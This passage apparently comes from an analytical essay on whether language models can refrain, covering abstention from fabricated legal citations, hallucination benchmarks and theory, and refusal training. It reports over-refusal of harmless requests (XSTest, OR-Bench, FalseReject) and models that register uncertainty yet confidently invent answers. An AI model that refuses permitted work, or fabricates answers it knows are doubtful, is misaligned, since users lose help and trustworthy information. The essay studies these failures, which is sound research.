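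Another experiment found that prohibitions worked very well. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 136 writing tasks, such as describing an arctic environment, each paired with one of 17 subjects. The model named the subject in 10.0 percent of its answers when the prompt did not mention it, in 48.3 percent when the prompt asked for it, and in none when the prompt forbade it. The zero needs some caution, because the researchers' analyses of the prohibitions excluded answers that named the forbidden subject.

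They also trained simple detectors to recognise each subject from the model's internal activity. At the layer where the effect was largest, the average score was 0.16 when the prompt did not mention the subject and 0.79 when the prompt forbade it. The increase is partly because the prohibition contains the word, but the score was still 0.66 when the prompt described the subject without naming it. Overall, the detectors recognised a subject more easily when the prompt asked for it than when the prompt forbade it, so Ramnauth and Scassellati do not claim to have found the full white-bear effect.

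Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a stronger effect in most of the nine open models they tested. Their 5,000 prompts named a topic, prohibited a certain word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They found that the word was unusually probable just after the prohibition. However, they mainly compared this with the word's probability after the longest stretches of text, so a positive result may only mean that a word is more probable when it was mentioned recently. The largest of the newer models, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no rebound. None of the three experiments included a leading commercial model.

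Suppose every prohibition backfires on a model. If we treat prohibiting A as the way to make the model try to refrain, it fails the test, even though it almost never does A when nobody mentions A. That result seems right as far as it goes, because not doing something that never came up is not refraining. But Harding and Sharadin require success only under some background conditions, so a tester must also try prompts that avoid naming A. Rana suggests "Do not mention any cities" in place of "Do not say Paris", but did not test it. A failure with one prohibition doesn't settle whether the prohibition was badly worded or the model can't refrain.

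### A model that never tries

To apply their definition, Harding and Sharadin collect a model's outputs, discard those that do not aim at X, and check whether the rest succeed. This makes sense for arithmetic, where a model that repeated a phrase instead of adding has not shown that it adds badly. But when X is refraining, discarding the outputs that are not attempts to refrain also removes nearly all the failures to refrain.

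An instruction not to guess made Llama-3.1-8B abstain in over a third of runs and Mistral-7B in fewer than one in fifty, but both models get the same perfect score on this test. A run in which the model names a case as confidently as before does not look like an attempt to abstain, so we have to discard it. That leaves only the abstentions, all of which succeeded. An attempt to withhold a citation can fail, for instance if the model says that it can't verify any decision and then names one anyway, but usually trying to withhold a citation is the same thing as withholding it.

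If a model never tried to abstain, the claim that it would refrain if it tried would be only vacuously true, because there would be no attempts to check. Harding and Sharadin see part of this problem. They warn against relying on a result when a model tries on only a narrow range of requests, and suggest looking at its internal states in such cases. Their warning makes Mistral's perfect score weak evidence, but it does not show whether the model is unable to abstain or merely disinclined to.

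This is a version of the best-known objection to the conditional analysis. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone, whom Kittle calls Larry, with a pathological aversion to red candy. If Larry tried to take a red piece from a bowl, he would succeed, but his aversion makes him unable to try. So the conditional is true even though Larry can't take the candy.

Kittle argues that the analysis becomes circular if we add that the person must also be able to try. Trying to take the candy is not a separate act that comes before taking it, so asking whether Larry can try is asking the original question again. Moore's version does better here because choosing is a particular kind of act, and we could give a separate account of the ability to choose.

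Harding and Sharadin avoid some of this because they sort the outputs a model produces and don't need to imagine it trying to refrain. But if no prompt makes a model aim at withholding, we can't learn from sorting its outputs whether it resembles Larry or someone who simply likes candy.

### A model that something else stops

The firm might attach a program that deletes every citation before the lawyer sees it. Suppose the model tries to withhold a citation but fails: it gives its warning and then cites an invented case. The lawyer still gets an answer with no citation, so if we score what she sees, we would count the attempt as a success.

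Harding and Sharadin discuss filters only as obstacles. They say that a model behind a perfect filter keeps its general ability to produce harmful text but lacks the ability in that deployment, because the filter "masks" it. But when we test the ability to refrain, the same filter makes the model look more able than it is. Under their definition, attempts need to succeed only in some background conditions, and those conditions can include a filter, so a model could pass because the filter blocked its harmful text. We therefore have to score the text as the model wrote it, before filtering, just as we judge whether Locke's sleeper chooses to stay without considering whether the door is locked.

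### "Cannot but"

Kittle's main target is a more elaborate conditional analysis that the philosophers Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan published in 2017. They allow what a person tries to do to differ from what we say she can do. On their analysis, someone can do X if there is a practically available course of action such that, if she tried it, she would do X. A course of action is practically available, roughly, if she could reasonably choose it given the goal of doing X or of not doing X. This explains why I can't open a safe whose combination I don't know, even though dialling the right numbers would open it.

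They also discuss sentences such as "Lara cannot but eat another cookie right now". "Cannot but" stands to "can" as "must" stands to "may", since to say that Lara cannot but eat is to say that it is not the case that she can avoid eating. The two analyses therefore go together:

- Lara can eat another cookie if some available course would lead to her eating one.
- Lara cannot but eat another cookie if every available course would lead to her eating one.

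A model may be unable to refrain from A even if it is not compelled to do A. Lara is compelled to eat another cookie only if she eats one on every course available to her, so she is not compelled if she could leave now to catch her train without eating one. If she leaves with her mind on the train, she hasn't refrained from eating, and it doesn't follow that she could leave the cookie alone while sitting beside the plate and wanting it. Similarly, the firm's model is not compelled to fabricate a case if one available reply cites the same famous real decision whatever the question. A model that always gave that reply would never invent a case, but it would not be refraining from inventing one.

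Kittle argues that the analysis does not escape Lehrer's objection. Mandelkern and his colleagues say that taking the candy may not be practically available to Larry, because his phobia is too severe for anyone to take seriously the idea of his trying. Kittle replies that Larry may not know he has a phobia. He can then think it over and decide in favour of the red candy, but he still can't try to take it, and the analysis wrongly implies that he can. A model that wrote in its working notes that it should admit it had no case to cite, and then cited one anyway, would look rather like Larry in this version of the example.

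Kittle also presents a dilemma. If "practically available" does not capture what it is to be able to try, counterexamples like Larry remain. If it does, it already explains what it is to be able to act, because trying is acting, so the analysis no longer needs the "if".

The test also has difficulty with things that do not try at all. Mandelkern and his colleagues say that an elevator can carry three thousand pounds if its operator has an available action that would lead it to carry them. Kittle answers that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction even if no one is in a position to do anything with it. The elevator account fits language models better than Kittle's asteroid does, since someone always writes the prompt. "The model can withhold the citation" would then mean that the lawyer could type something that would lead the model to withhold it. That is useful to know, but it is a fact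 about what the lawyer can bring about.

### The burning house

This is close to Alvarez's complaint that the condition in a conditional analysis may be outside the agent's control. Adding a second conditional does not help. A vending machine would give tea if someone pressed one button and coffee if someone pressed the other, but it does not control which drink comes out, so its power is one-way in her terms.

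Yet Alvarez relies on a conditional herself in *Agency and Two-way Powers*. She argues that the mother who rushed into the burning house could have stayed outside, because she would have stayed outside if she had heard that going in made her children more likely to die.

These positions are consistent if the conditional is evidence for the ability, not an account of what it consists in. The news gave the mother only a motive, so her response to it reveals an ability she already had. An opponent will say this shows only that she could have stayed outside with different motives. Alvarez again answers that motives are a condition for using an ability, not for having it. If the opponent insists that she couldn't have had different motives, Alvarez replies that it still follows only that she would not have stayed outside. This keeps "could" apart from "would", but it also means that her ability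 to stay outside gives no assurance that she ever would.

A sedative would keep the mother outside, as the news would, but we wouldn't conclude from this that she had been able to refrain from going in. So whether a changed prompt can show the same thing as the news depends on what it changes.

| What the new prompt adds | Example | What it shows if the model now withholds the citation |
|---|---|---|
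| A reason | A warning that the court will reject a brief that cites a non-existent case | It probably had the ability already, like the mother |
| Knowledge | A complete list of the real decisions on the point | It may have gained an ability that it lacked |
| An opportunity | Permission to answer "none" where the software had forced a choice | It may have had the ability but no chance to use it |
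| A trigger | A meaningless string that happens to make citations less probable | Little about refraining, since the string works like the sedative |

Harding and Sharadin would accept that a prompt can reveal an existing ability. They point out that rewording a prompt often improves a model's performance, and that some prompts make a model answer requests it otherwise refuses. They think the model has the same ability whichever prompt is used. This is plausible because the prompt does not change the weights. However, the mother cared about her children before anyone spoke to her, and it is unclear whether a model cares about court rules before a prompt mentions them. A prompt that casts the model as a scrupulous lawyer may supply the concern as well as the reason. Even so, the weights must already enable the model to act on such a concern, which is enough for a general ability to withhold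 the citation.

A tester can distinguish reasons from triggers by comparing prompts. In a control condition of Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment, the prompt forbade an unrelated subject, such as flowers. The model then named the original subject in 12.3 percent of its answers, about as often as with no prohibition. So the prohibitions that worked did so because of what they forbade, not merely because they were prohibitions.

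### A two-sided condition

Together, these repairs suggest a better test. A model can refrain from A in a certain kind of situation if, with its weights unchanged, it meets three conditions:

1. When it has good reason to do A, it reliably does A.
2. When it has good reason not to do A, it reliably leaves A out of the text that it writes itself.
3. The reason makes the difference. The same reason in other words has the same effect, and a similar prompt that gives no such reason does not.

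The ignorant model fails the first condition. The model that never tries to withhold A fails the second, because we now count the runs in which it did not try. A filter that deletes A does not affect the result, because we look at what the model wrote before filtering. A model for which prohibitions backfire may still pass if it responds to a reason that does not name A.

If we keep every run, a model may fail the test even though it can refrain. Someone who ignores a good reason may be stubborn, and the reason we chose may not influence the model. So passing is good evidence that a model can refrain, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't.

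Passing the test shows only a general ability, because the test concerns a kind of situation. It does not establish that the model could have withheld the citation on the occasion when it gave the lawyer an invented one. It also does not show that the choice is up to the model. A program that recognised a thousand ways of saying "leave out the citation", with or without a reason, might pass, and Alvarez could still say that the person who writes the prompt decides what the program does.

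People also respond to what others tell them, and we don't conclude that the mother's decision was up to whoever brought the news. But she can weigh the news against other things and reject it if the source is unreliable. Ignoring bad reasons, such as a demand to withhold a genuine and useful decision because it is Tuesday, would therefore count in a model's favour. The three conditions don't test for this.

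The third condition is also hard to check from outside, because a model may respond to some feature that merely accompanies good reasons, such as a stern tone. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour can't separate two abilities that always produce the same outputs, and that researchers may have to look inside the model. Rana did something like this by inserting the model's internal activity from a run without the prohibition into a run with it. Where the model had been complying, inserting activity at the second-to-last layer raised the probability of the forbidden word by 24 percentage points on average, while inserting it at the early layers had no effect. This is good evidence that the prohibition changed what the model was about to write, but it doesn't show whether the model treated the prohibition as a reason.

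## Not fabricating

A developer who says that the law firm's model can avoid making things up means more than that it sometimes doesn't fabricate. The two-sided condition requires the model to cite a decision when it has a real one and abstain when it has none. The model may lack the opportunity to do this, because the situation gives it no way to abstain. It may lack the ability, because it can't distinguish a decision it remembers from one it is inventing. Or the failure may be a matter of propensity, where the model registers that it has nothing to cite and cites something anyway.

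### Tests that leave no room for "I don't know"

Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten benchmarks from influential public rankings and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

Some of the nine, such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, are multiple-choice exams without a "don't know" option, so a model that lacks the answer has no opportunity to abstain, as in the original version of the test that Demir adapted. On SWE-bench, which asks models to fix software bugs, a model could reply that it has no fix, but it would score zero, the same as for a fix that doesn't work. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, uses language models to mark replies to real users out of ten. Under its instructions, a reply that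 doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score less than a partly invented answer.

When a test scores blank answers as zero, a model has no reason to leave a question blank, but the test still allows it to. If the format forces an answer, we learn very little from a wrong answer about whether the model can abstain.

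### What a wrong answer should cost

Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have discouraged guessing by deducting marks for errors. Kalai and colleagues apply this to language models. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

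p − (1 − p) × L

by answering. Answering beats abstaining when this is more than 0, which is the case when p is greater than L / (1 + L). If we call that threshold t and solve for L, we get the penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t:

L = t / (1 − t)

If the firm wants a citation only when the model is more than 75 percent sure of it, t is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2, and the 2026 version corrects it.) The table shows a model's expected score for answering.

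| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The top row shows how most benchmarks work now, where answering always gives a better expected score than abstaining. Under the scoring in the bottom row, a model should abstain even when it is 80 percent sure.

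A model can't respond to a penalty it doesn't know about, so Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it gives the most useful reply that meets whatever level of confidence the prompt sets. Behavioural calibration is close to the ability the firm wants, because the stated penalty is a reason to abstain and the model has to respond to it.

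One result suggests that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, has some ability to refrain from fabricating. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, it left 63.2 percent unanswered when the prompt did not mention marking, and 1.5 percent when the prompt told it to make its best guess. With that instruction, its right answers rose only from 16.0 to 21.8 percent of the questions, while its wrong answers rose from 20.8 to 76.7 percent. Before the instruction, about 43 percent of the answers it gave were right. If its results on the questions it had already answered stayed about the same, only about 9 percent of the extra answers were right, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. An older model, o4-mini, left only 2.6 percent of the questions unanswered and got 76.8 percent wrong. That shows a strong propensity to guess, but not an inability to abstain, because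 no prompt in this comparison gave o4-mini a reason to abstain.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put the same questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 at several levels of stakes. They described the stakes as partial credit for abstaining, which can set the same confidence threshold for answering as a penalty for errors. The models abstained more as the stakes rose. With a penalty of 1, stating the stakes raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

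These models had the opportunity and a reason to abstain. They responded to the reason, but not enough. Each may have overestimated its chance of being right, which is a lack of ability, or given the instruction too little weight, which is a matter of propensity. The scores don't distinguish between the two.

### Does a language model have to make things up?

Kalai and colleagues think that it doesn't, although they prove that errors are to be expected from a base model, which is the product of the first long stage of training. Their proof compares producing statements with judging them. Suppose we show a base model a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the source of its training text and half of them errors picked at random. We count the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Then

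error rate when producing text ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid replies. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's own output that it would accept and the share of the training text that it would accept. Pretraining normally keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling some of its probabilities.

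A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is only about 0.005. If the date was not in the training text, the model can't distinguish it from the wrong ones, so it judges dates badly and must also make many errors when it produces them. Kalai and colleagues estimate from a related result that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

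References to publications do not fit this pattern well. Most should appear many times in training text, because authors list their work on web pages and CVs and other people cite it, yet models are known for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing publication titles. The same may be true of court decisions, which later judgments cite repeatedly. If so, the firm's model may fabricate even when the relevant decision appeared several times in its training text.

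The proof allows a model to avoid hallucinating by making δ large, which it can do by abstaining more often than the people who wrote its training text. Kalai and colleagues describe a system, made of a calculator and a database of questions and answers, that never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, they conclude that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a language model can abstain when it is uncertain.

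This shows that nothing in logic or statistics forces a model to fabricate. A model can also avoid fabrication by always abstaining, but the two-sided condition rules this out because such a model never cites anything. The database does much better because it answers when it has the relevant entry and abstains when it doesn't. A language model has no list of entries to check, only weights, so whether it can abstain at the right moments depends on whether it has some usable signal of what it knows. The database example doesn't show whether it has one.

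Such a signal may be easier to acquire than the knowledge itself. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can just decline questions in it. A model with some knowledge of Māori has to estimate how reliable each answer is. The firm's model is in this harder position because its knowledge of law is extensive but incomplete.

The definition of an error also matters. The 2025 proof extends a framework that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis of that framework, notes that the framework has no notion of truth apart from the source of the training documents. The paper gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia, which by this definition hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. The firm, however, only wants to know whether the decision exists.

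### The cost in breadth

Other theorists have asked what a system gives up if it never produces anything invalid. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this as a game. An opponent secretly picks a language, which here means any set of strings, from a list of candidates and reveals its members one at a time. The player has to keep producing new strings, and succeeds if, from some point on, all of them belong to the language. They found a strategy that succeeds for every countable list of candidates, but they describe it as first covering the language broadly while making mistakes, then sacrificing breadth to keep its output valid.

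Kalai and colleagues summarise later work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. But a model that avoids invalid output need not lose nearly all its breadth. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measured breadth by density, roughly the proportion of the language that the output covers. Earlier strategies could end up with a density of zero, but Kleinberg and Wei found one whose density always stays above zero. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies strategies that may make mistakes at a certain rate. It proves that for every density and every rate of mistakes, there is a collection of languages for which a strategy can achieve that combination but no stricter one. It is still an open question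 when a strategy can gain breadth by making more mistakes.

These theorems don't show that the firm's model must invent cases, because the player in the game gets no questions and has no way to abstain. In legal research, the closest equivalent to losing breadth is abstaining on questions that the model would have answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiment shows how large this loss can be. They had each model answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers were consistent, and the system abstained if they were not. The table gives the results for prompts that did not mention the marking. The figures for wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

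| Model | Right, wrong and abstained, without the check | Right, wrong and abstained, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28%, 1% | 61%, 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 42%, 14%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47%, 4% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 34%, 20%, 46% |

Every model lost some right answers. Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. A law firm would probably accept that tradeoff, but a developer whose model competes on accuracy would not.

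The check used no outside information. Disagreement between a model's two answers was a sign that it was guessing, yet in a single run it usually answered anyway. This suggests that the models had information that they did not use. But the extra abstentions came from the software around the model, so they are not evidence that the model can abstain by itself.

### The "can't answer" pathway

To abstain on its own, a model needs some internal signal that it has no real answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They traced how the model's features (patterns of internal activity with a recognisable meaning) affect one another as it produces a reply.

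"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) found that when a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku a question, features for declining to answer are active by default, and the model answers only if something suppresses them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognises the name, and this activates features for knowing the answer. These suppress the declining features, and the model replies that he plays basketball. When the question is about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, nothing suppresses the declining features, and the model replies that it doesn't know.

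To test whether these features cause the reply, Lindsey and colleagues changed them while the model was working. When they activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model fairly consistently answered that he plays chess. The same model abstained or fabricated on the same question, depending on the state of this pathway.

The pathway can also misfire without any interference. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes what happens when a user asks for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model recognises his name, which suppresses the declining features even though it can't recall one of his papers, and it then names a famous paper by other people. The signal depends on whether the name is familiar, when the user needs it to depend on whether the model can recall the answer. If the firm's model works in the same way, its riskiest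 questions may be those about unfamiliar decisions by famous judges and courts.

Researchers made open models refuse questions about people the models knew by strengthening one internal signal. Strengthening another made the models invent details about unknown people whom they would otherwise have declined to discuss. The researchers found both signals in the base model, and they suggest that its later training as a chatbot made use of this existing mechanism. If so, the base model could distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones before it learned to reply "I don't know".

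Claude 3.5 Haiku has two opposed tendencies, and their relative strength determines its reply. On Buckareff's account, this is much of what a developer should look for, and it shows that the model has the parts of an ability to abstain. The Karpathy case shows that the ability is unreliable. Like the man who did not know that his button would start a war, the model had a general ability to decline but no warning that this was an occasion to use it. The interventions resemble Black's interference with Jones, since they show what the pathway does but not that the model has any control over it.

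### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions. It combined 17 existing datasets with three made by deleting essential information from mathematics and science problems. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others concern events after the model's training, do not make clear what the user wants or leave out necessary details. For example, someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but doesn't say how much the dog weighs.

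Any reply that did not answer directly counted as an abstention, including one that only expressed uncertainty or pointed out a false premise. Another language model judged the replies, and it correctly judged 88 percent of a sample that people had also labelled. The main measure was recall, the proportion of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

Recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of well-known unanswered questions to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Models that knew more were generally no better at recognising when a question could not be answered, and size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights.

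Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average, and they were worse at abstaining even on mathematics and science, where they are supposed to excel. In many cases they invented the missing information and then solved the problem. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, it got more answers right, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar experiment.

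Kirichenko and colleagues describe the failure as a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty", but some of their results point to propensity instead. A standing instruction that described when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly lowering precision, the proportion of abstentions that were appropriate. If the instruction had only made the models more likely to abstain in general, they would also have abstained on many answerable questions, and precision would have fallen. The instruction seems to have drawn on an unused ability to recognise some unanswerable questions.

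The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written working but not in their final answers, which supports the same conclusion. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. That would be a failure of propensity, similar to the version of Larry who decides to take the red candy and then doesn't.

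Doubt in a model's working doesn't always mean the model has recognised a problem, though. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted such doubts as abstentions, precision fell, especially for models like s1.1, whose training encourages them to keep questioning themselves. If a model doubts everything, its doubts don't show which problems it has recognised. The results suggest that the tested models had a partial ability to abstain but a much weaker propensity to do so, and that rewarding right answers in training weakened the propensity further. Every model tested dates from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results are old by the standards of the field.

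### How often newer models make things up

Newer benchmarks deduct points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes one from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues compiled its 6,000 questions on 42 topics from academic and industry sources. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one and an abstention scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Total scores range from −100 to 100. At the benchmark's release in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. All the others gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones, though they could have abstained.

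The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis (2025) defines as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get right. It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often its answers are false.

*Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, by karozieminski, reports that in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86 percent, against 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it abstained on. GPT-5.5 got 57 percent of all the questions right, so it got about 37 percent wrong and abstained on about 6 percent. A model that got 20 percent right, got 40 percent wrong and abstained on the rest would have a hallucination rate of 50 percent but would give more false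 answers than GPT-5.5.

These rates mainly reflect propensity. All three models abstained on some of the questions they couldn't answer, so none of them lacked the opportunity, and Claude Opus 4.7 abstained on nearly two thirds. But part of GPT-5.5's 86 percent may be due to a lack of ability. On some questions it will have been confident and mistaken, and a greater willingness to abstain when uncertain would not have prevented those errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds that a model may have the relevant facts but draw the wrong conclusion from them. In that case it could have answered correctly, so abstaining would only have been second best.

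System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, now include similar measurements. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's results on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult, human-written questions. Without a search tool, it answered 60.1 percent correctly, expressed uncertainty on 12.9 percent, and got 27 percent wrong. The older Claude Opus 4.6 got 41 percent right. Mythos Preview clearly had the opportunity to express uncertainty, and took it on about a third of the questions it did not get right. A tester would have to repeat the questions with different penalties in the prompt to find out how many of the wrong answers came from misplaced confidence and how many from a habit of answering.

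## Not complying and staying within instructions

If a lawyer asks the firm's model for help forging a judgment, the model should decline even if it is capable of helping. A developer who says the model can decline may mean that it refuses such requests at the outset, that it breaks off a harmful reply it has begun, or that it stays within its instructions while working on a long task on its own. A model may do one of these things well and another badly, so each needs its own evidence.

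### How developers train a model to refuse

The first stage of training doesn't give a model a settled habit of refusing. If someone asks it how to forge a judgment, it produces a likely continuation, which might be an explanation, a warning or more questions of the same kind. Developers then show it requests paired with good replies, some of them refusals, and adjust its weights to make those replies more probable. Later, the model writes its own replies, and people, or another model that applies written rules, score them, giving a refusal a high score if the request was for a forgery.

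If a developer rewarded only refusals, the model would learn to refuse everything. Training therefore also includes harmless requests, on which a refusal scores badly, and the model has to learn which requests to refuse from examples of both kinds.

OpenAI's researchers have since revised this procedure. In *Deliberative Alignment*, from 2024, they taught models the text of the company's safety rules and trained them to reason about the rules before replying. A year later, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, they scored each reply on its safety and usefulness instead of on whether the request was one to refuse. A model trained this way can give a partial answer instead of answering in full or refusing. If someone asks how courts authenticate their judgments, which a clerk or a forger might want to know, it can describe the system in outline and leave out what only a forger would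 need. This kind of refraining is harder to observe than a refusal, because a tester has to know the subject to notice what a helpful answer leaves out.

Complying with a harmful request and refusing a harmless one are both errors, and reducing one tends to increase the other. Suppose that complying with a harmful request does damage H, that refusing a harmless one does damage B, and that the probability that a given request is harmful is q. Refusing is the better policy when

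q × H > (1 − q) × B

which is the case when q is greater than B / (B + H). The rule has the same form as Kalai and colleagues' rule for when to guess. If helping a forger is 99 times as bad as turning away a clerk, the model should refuse any request that is more than 1 percent likely to come from a forger. Right at that threshold, it turns away 99 clerks for every forger. So a wrong refusal isn't always a defect in the model, since it may follow from a sensible view of the stakes.

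Because most requests are harmless, a model with low error rates can still be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 99 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. It refuses 99 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of its refusals are mistakes.

### Requests that only sound harmful

Paul Röttger and colleagues created *XSTest* in 2023 to measure how often AI models wrongly refuse requests. It contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Some of the harmless prompts use a violent word in an innocent sense, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Others ask for the definition of something dangerous or for information about a historical crime. Meta's Llama 2, running with its standard instructions, refused 38 percent of the harmless prompts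 outright and another 22 percent in part. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to oversensitivity to particular words.

That finding also weakens the evidence from the harmful half of the test. A model that refuses every prompt containing the word "kill" will get a perfect score if the tester uses only harmful prompts with that word. But the word acts as a trigger, like the meaningless string that happens to make citations less probable. The two-sided condition requires refusal to depend on the reason. Paired prompts test this directly by checking whether the model still refuses a harmful request when it is reworded and grants a harmless request in similar words.

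*OR-Bench*, which Justin Cui and colleagues published in 2024, does the same on a larger scale. They used language models to write 80,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, picked out about 1,000 that models found especially hard, and added 600 harmful ones. Across more than twenty models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. A model that was better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart would refuse more of the harmful ones and fewer of the harmless ones, so much of the difference between these models lay in how readily they refused.

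One of the two tendencies can be reduced without the other, though. *FalseReject* (2025) collected 16,000 such prompts in 44 categories and found that 29 leading models still refused too much. Further training on its examples substantially reduced wrong refusals without making the models less safe overall, so models can learn to make the distinction better.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, handles harmful requests, such as those for help planning a violent attack or committing fraud, more safely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol when carrying out tasks on a user's behalf. This claim covers only one kind of error, and Astra could have improved partly by refusing more requests of every kind. We would need its refusal rate on similar but harmless requests to know whether it did.

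Developers can also move the boundary after they have trained a model to recognise it. OpenAI changed its boundary for high-risk requests when tests showed that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had become easier to trick, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Moving the boundary reduces either wrongful refusals or wrongful compliance but increases the other, and a model can reduce both only by getting better at telling the requests apart.

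### Breaking off a reply

A model that would decline a request at the start may carry on once it has begun to help, because more help is then a likely continuation.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compared models' replies word by word before and after safety training, and found that the training had changed the probabilities mainly for the first few words. Even a model without safety training usually went on to refuse when its reply was started for it with the words of a refusal. Much of what looks like a general ability to decline may therefore be an ability to start a reply with a refusal. If so, a record of such refusals would tell us little about whether a model can stop partway through a reply.

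In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), Yiming Zhang, Jianfeng Chi and colleagues trained models to recover from unsafe openings. They gave a model a special marker that means "discard everything so far and begin again". Some training examples contained the start of an unsafe reply, then the marker, then a safe reply. They trained the model to produce the marker and the safe reply, but not the unsafe opening. In a second stage, they rewarded the model for using the marker after an unsafe opening and for leaving it out after a safe one. Without examples of safe openings, a model might discard good answers, which would be like refusing harmless requests.

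With this training, the share of unsafe replies from Llama-3-8B fell from 6.1 to 1.5 percent, and Zhang and colleagues found no loss of helpfulness. The model also resisted several deliberate attacks better, although they had not trained it on attacks. These were small models by today's standards, and 1.5 percent is still a lot of replies in a product with millions of users. But the result shows that the ability to stop is separate enough from the ability to decline at the start that a developer can train it on its own.

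Whether such a model refrains depends on which act we mean. It started a harmful reply but refrained from finishing it, since it could have written the rest and wrote something else. Unlike with an output filter, the model itself produces the marker, using the same weights that produced the harmful opening. Still, the software has to act on the marker, and a user who watches the reply appear word by word will see the opening before it is removed.

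Restarting a long answer is wasteful when one sentence has gone wrong. In *Backtracking for Safety* (2025), Bilgehan Sel and colleagues trained models to go back only as far as the problem and rewrite from there, which greatly reduced toxic passages in long replies with little loss of speed. Qi and colleagues instead trained models on replies that begin badly and then turn into refusals. Their models still refused further into a reply, without using a marker.

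### Passing a test by breaking the specification

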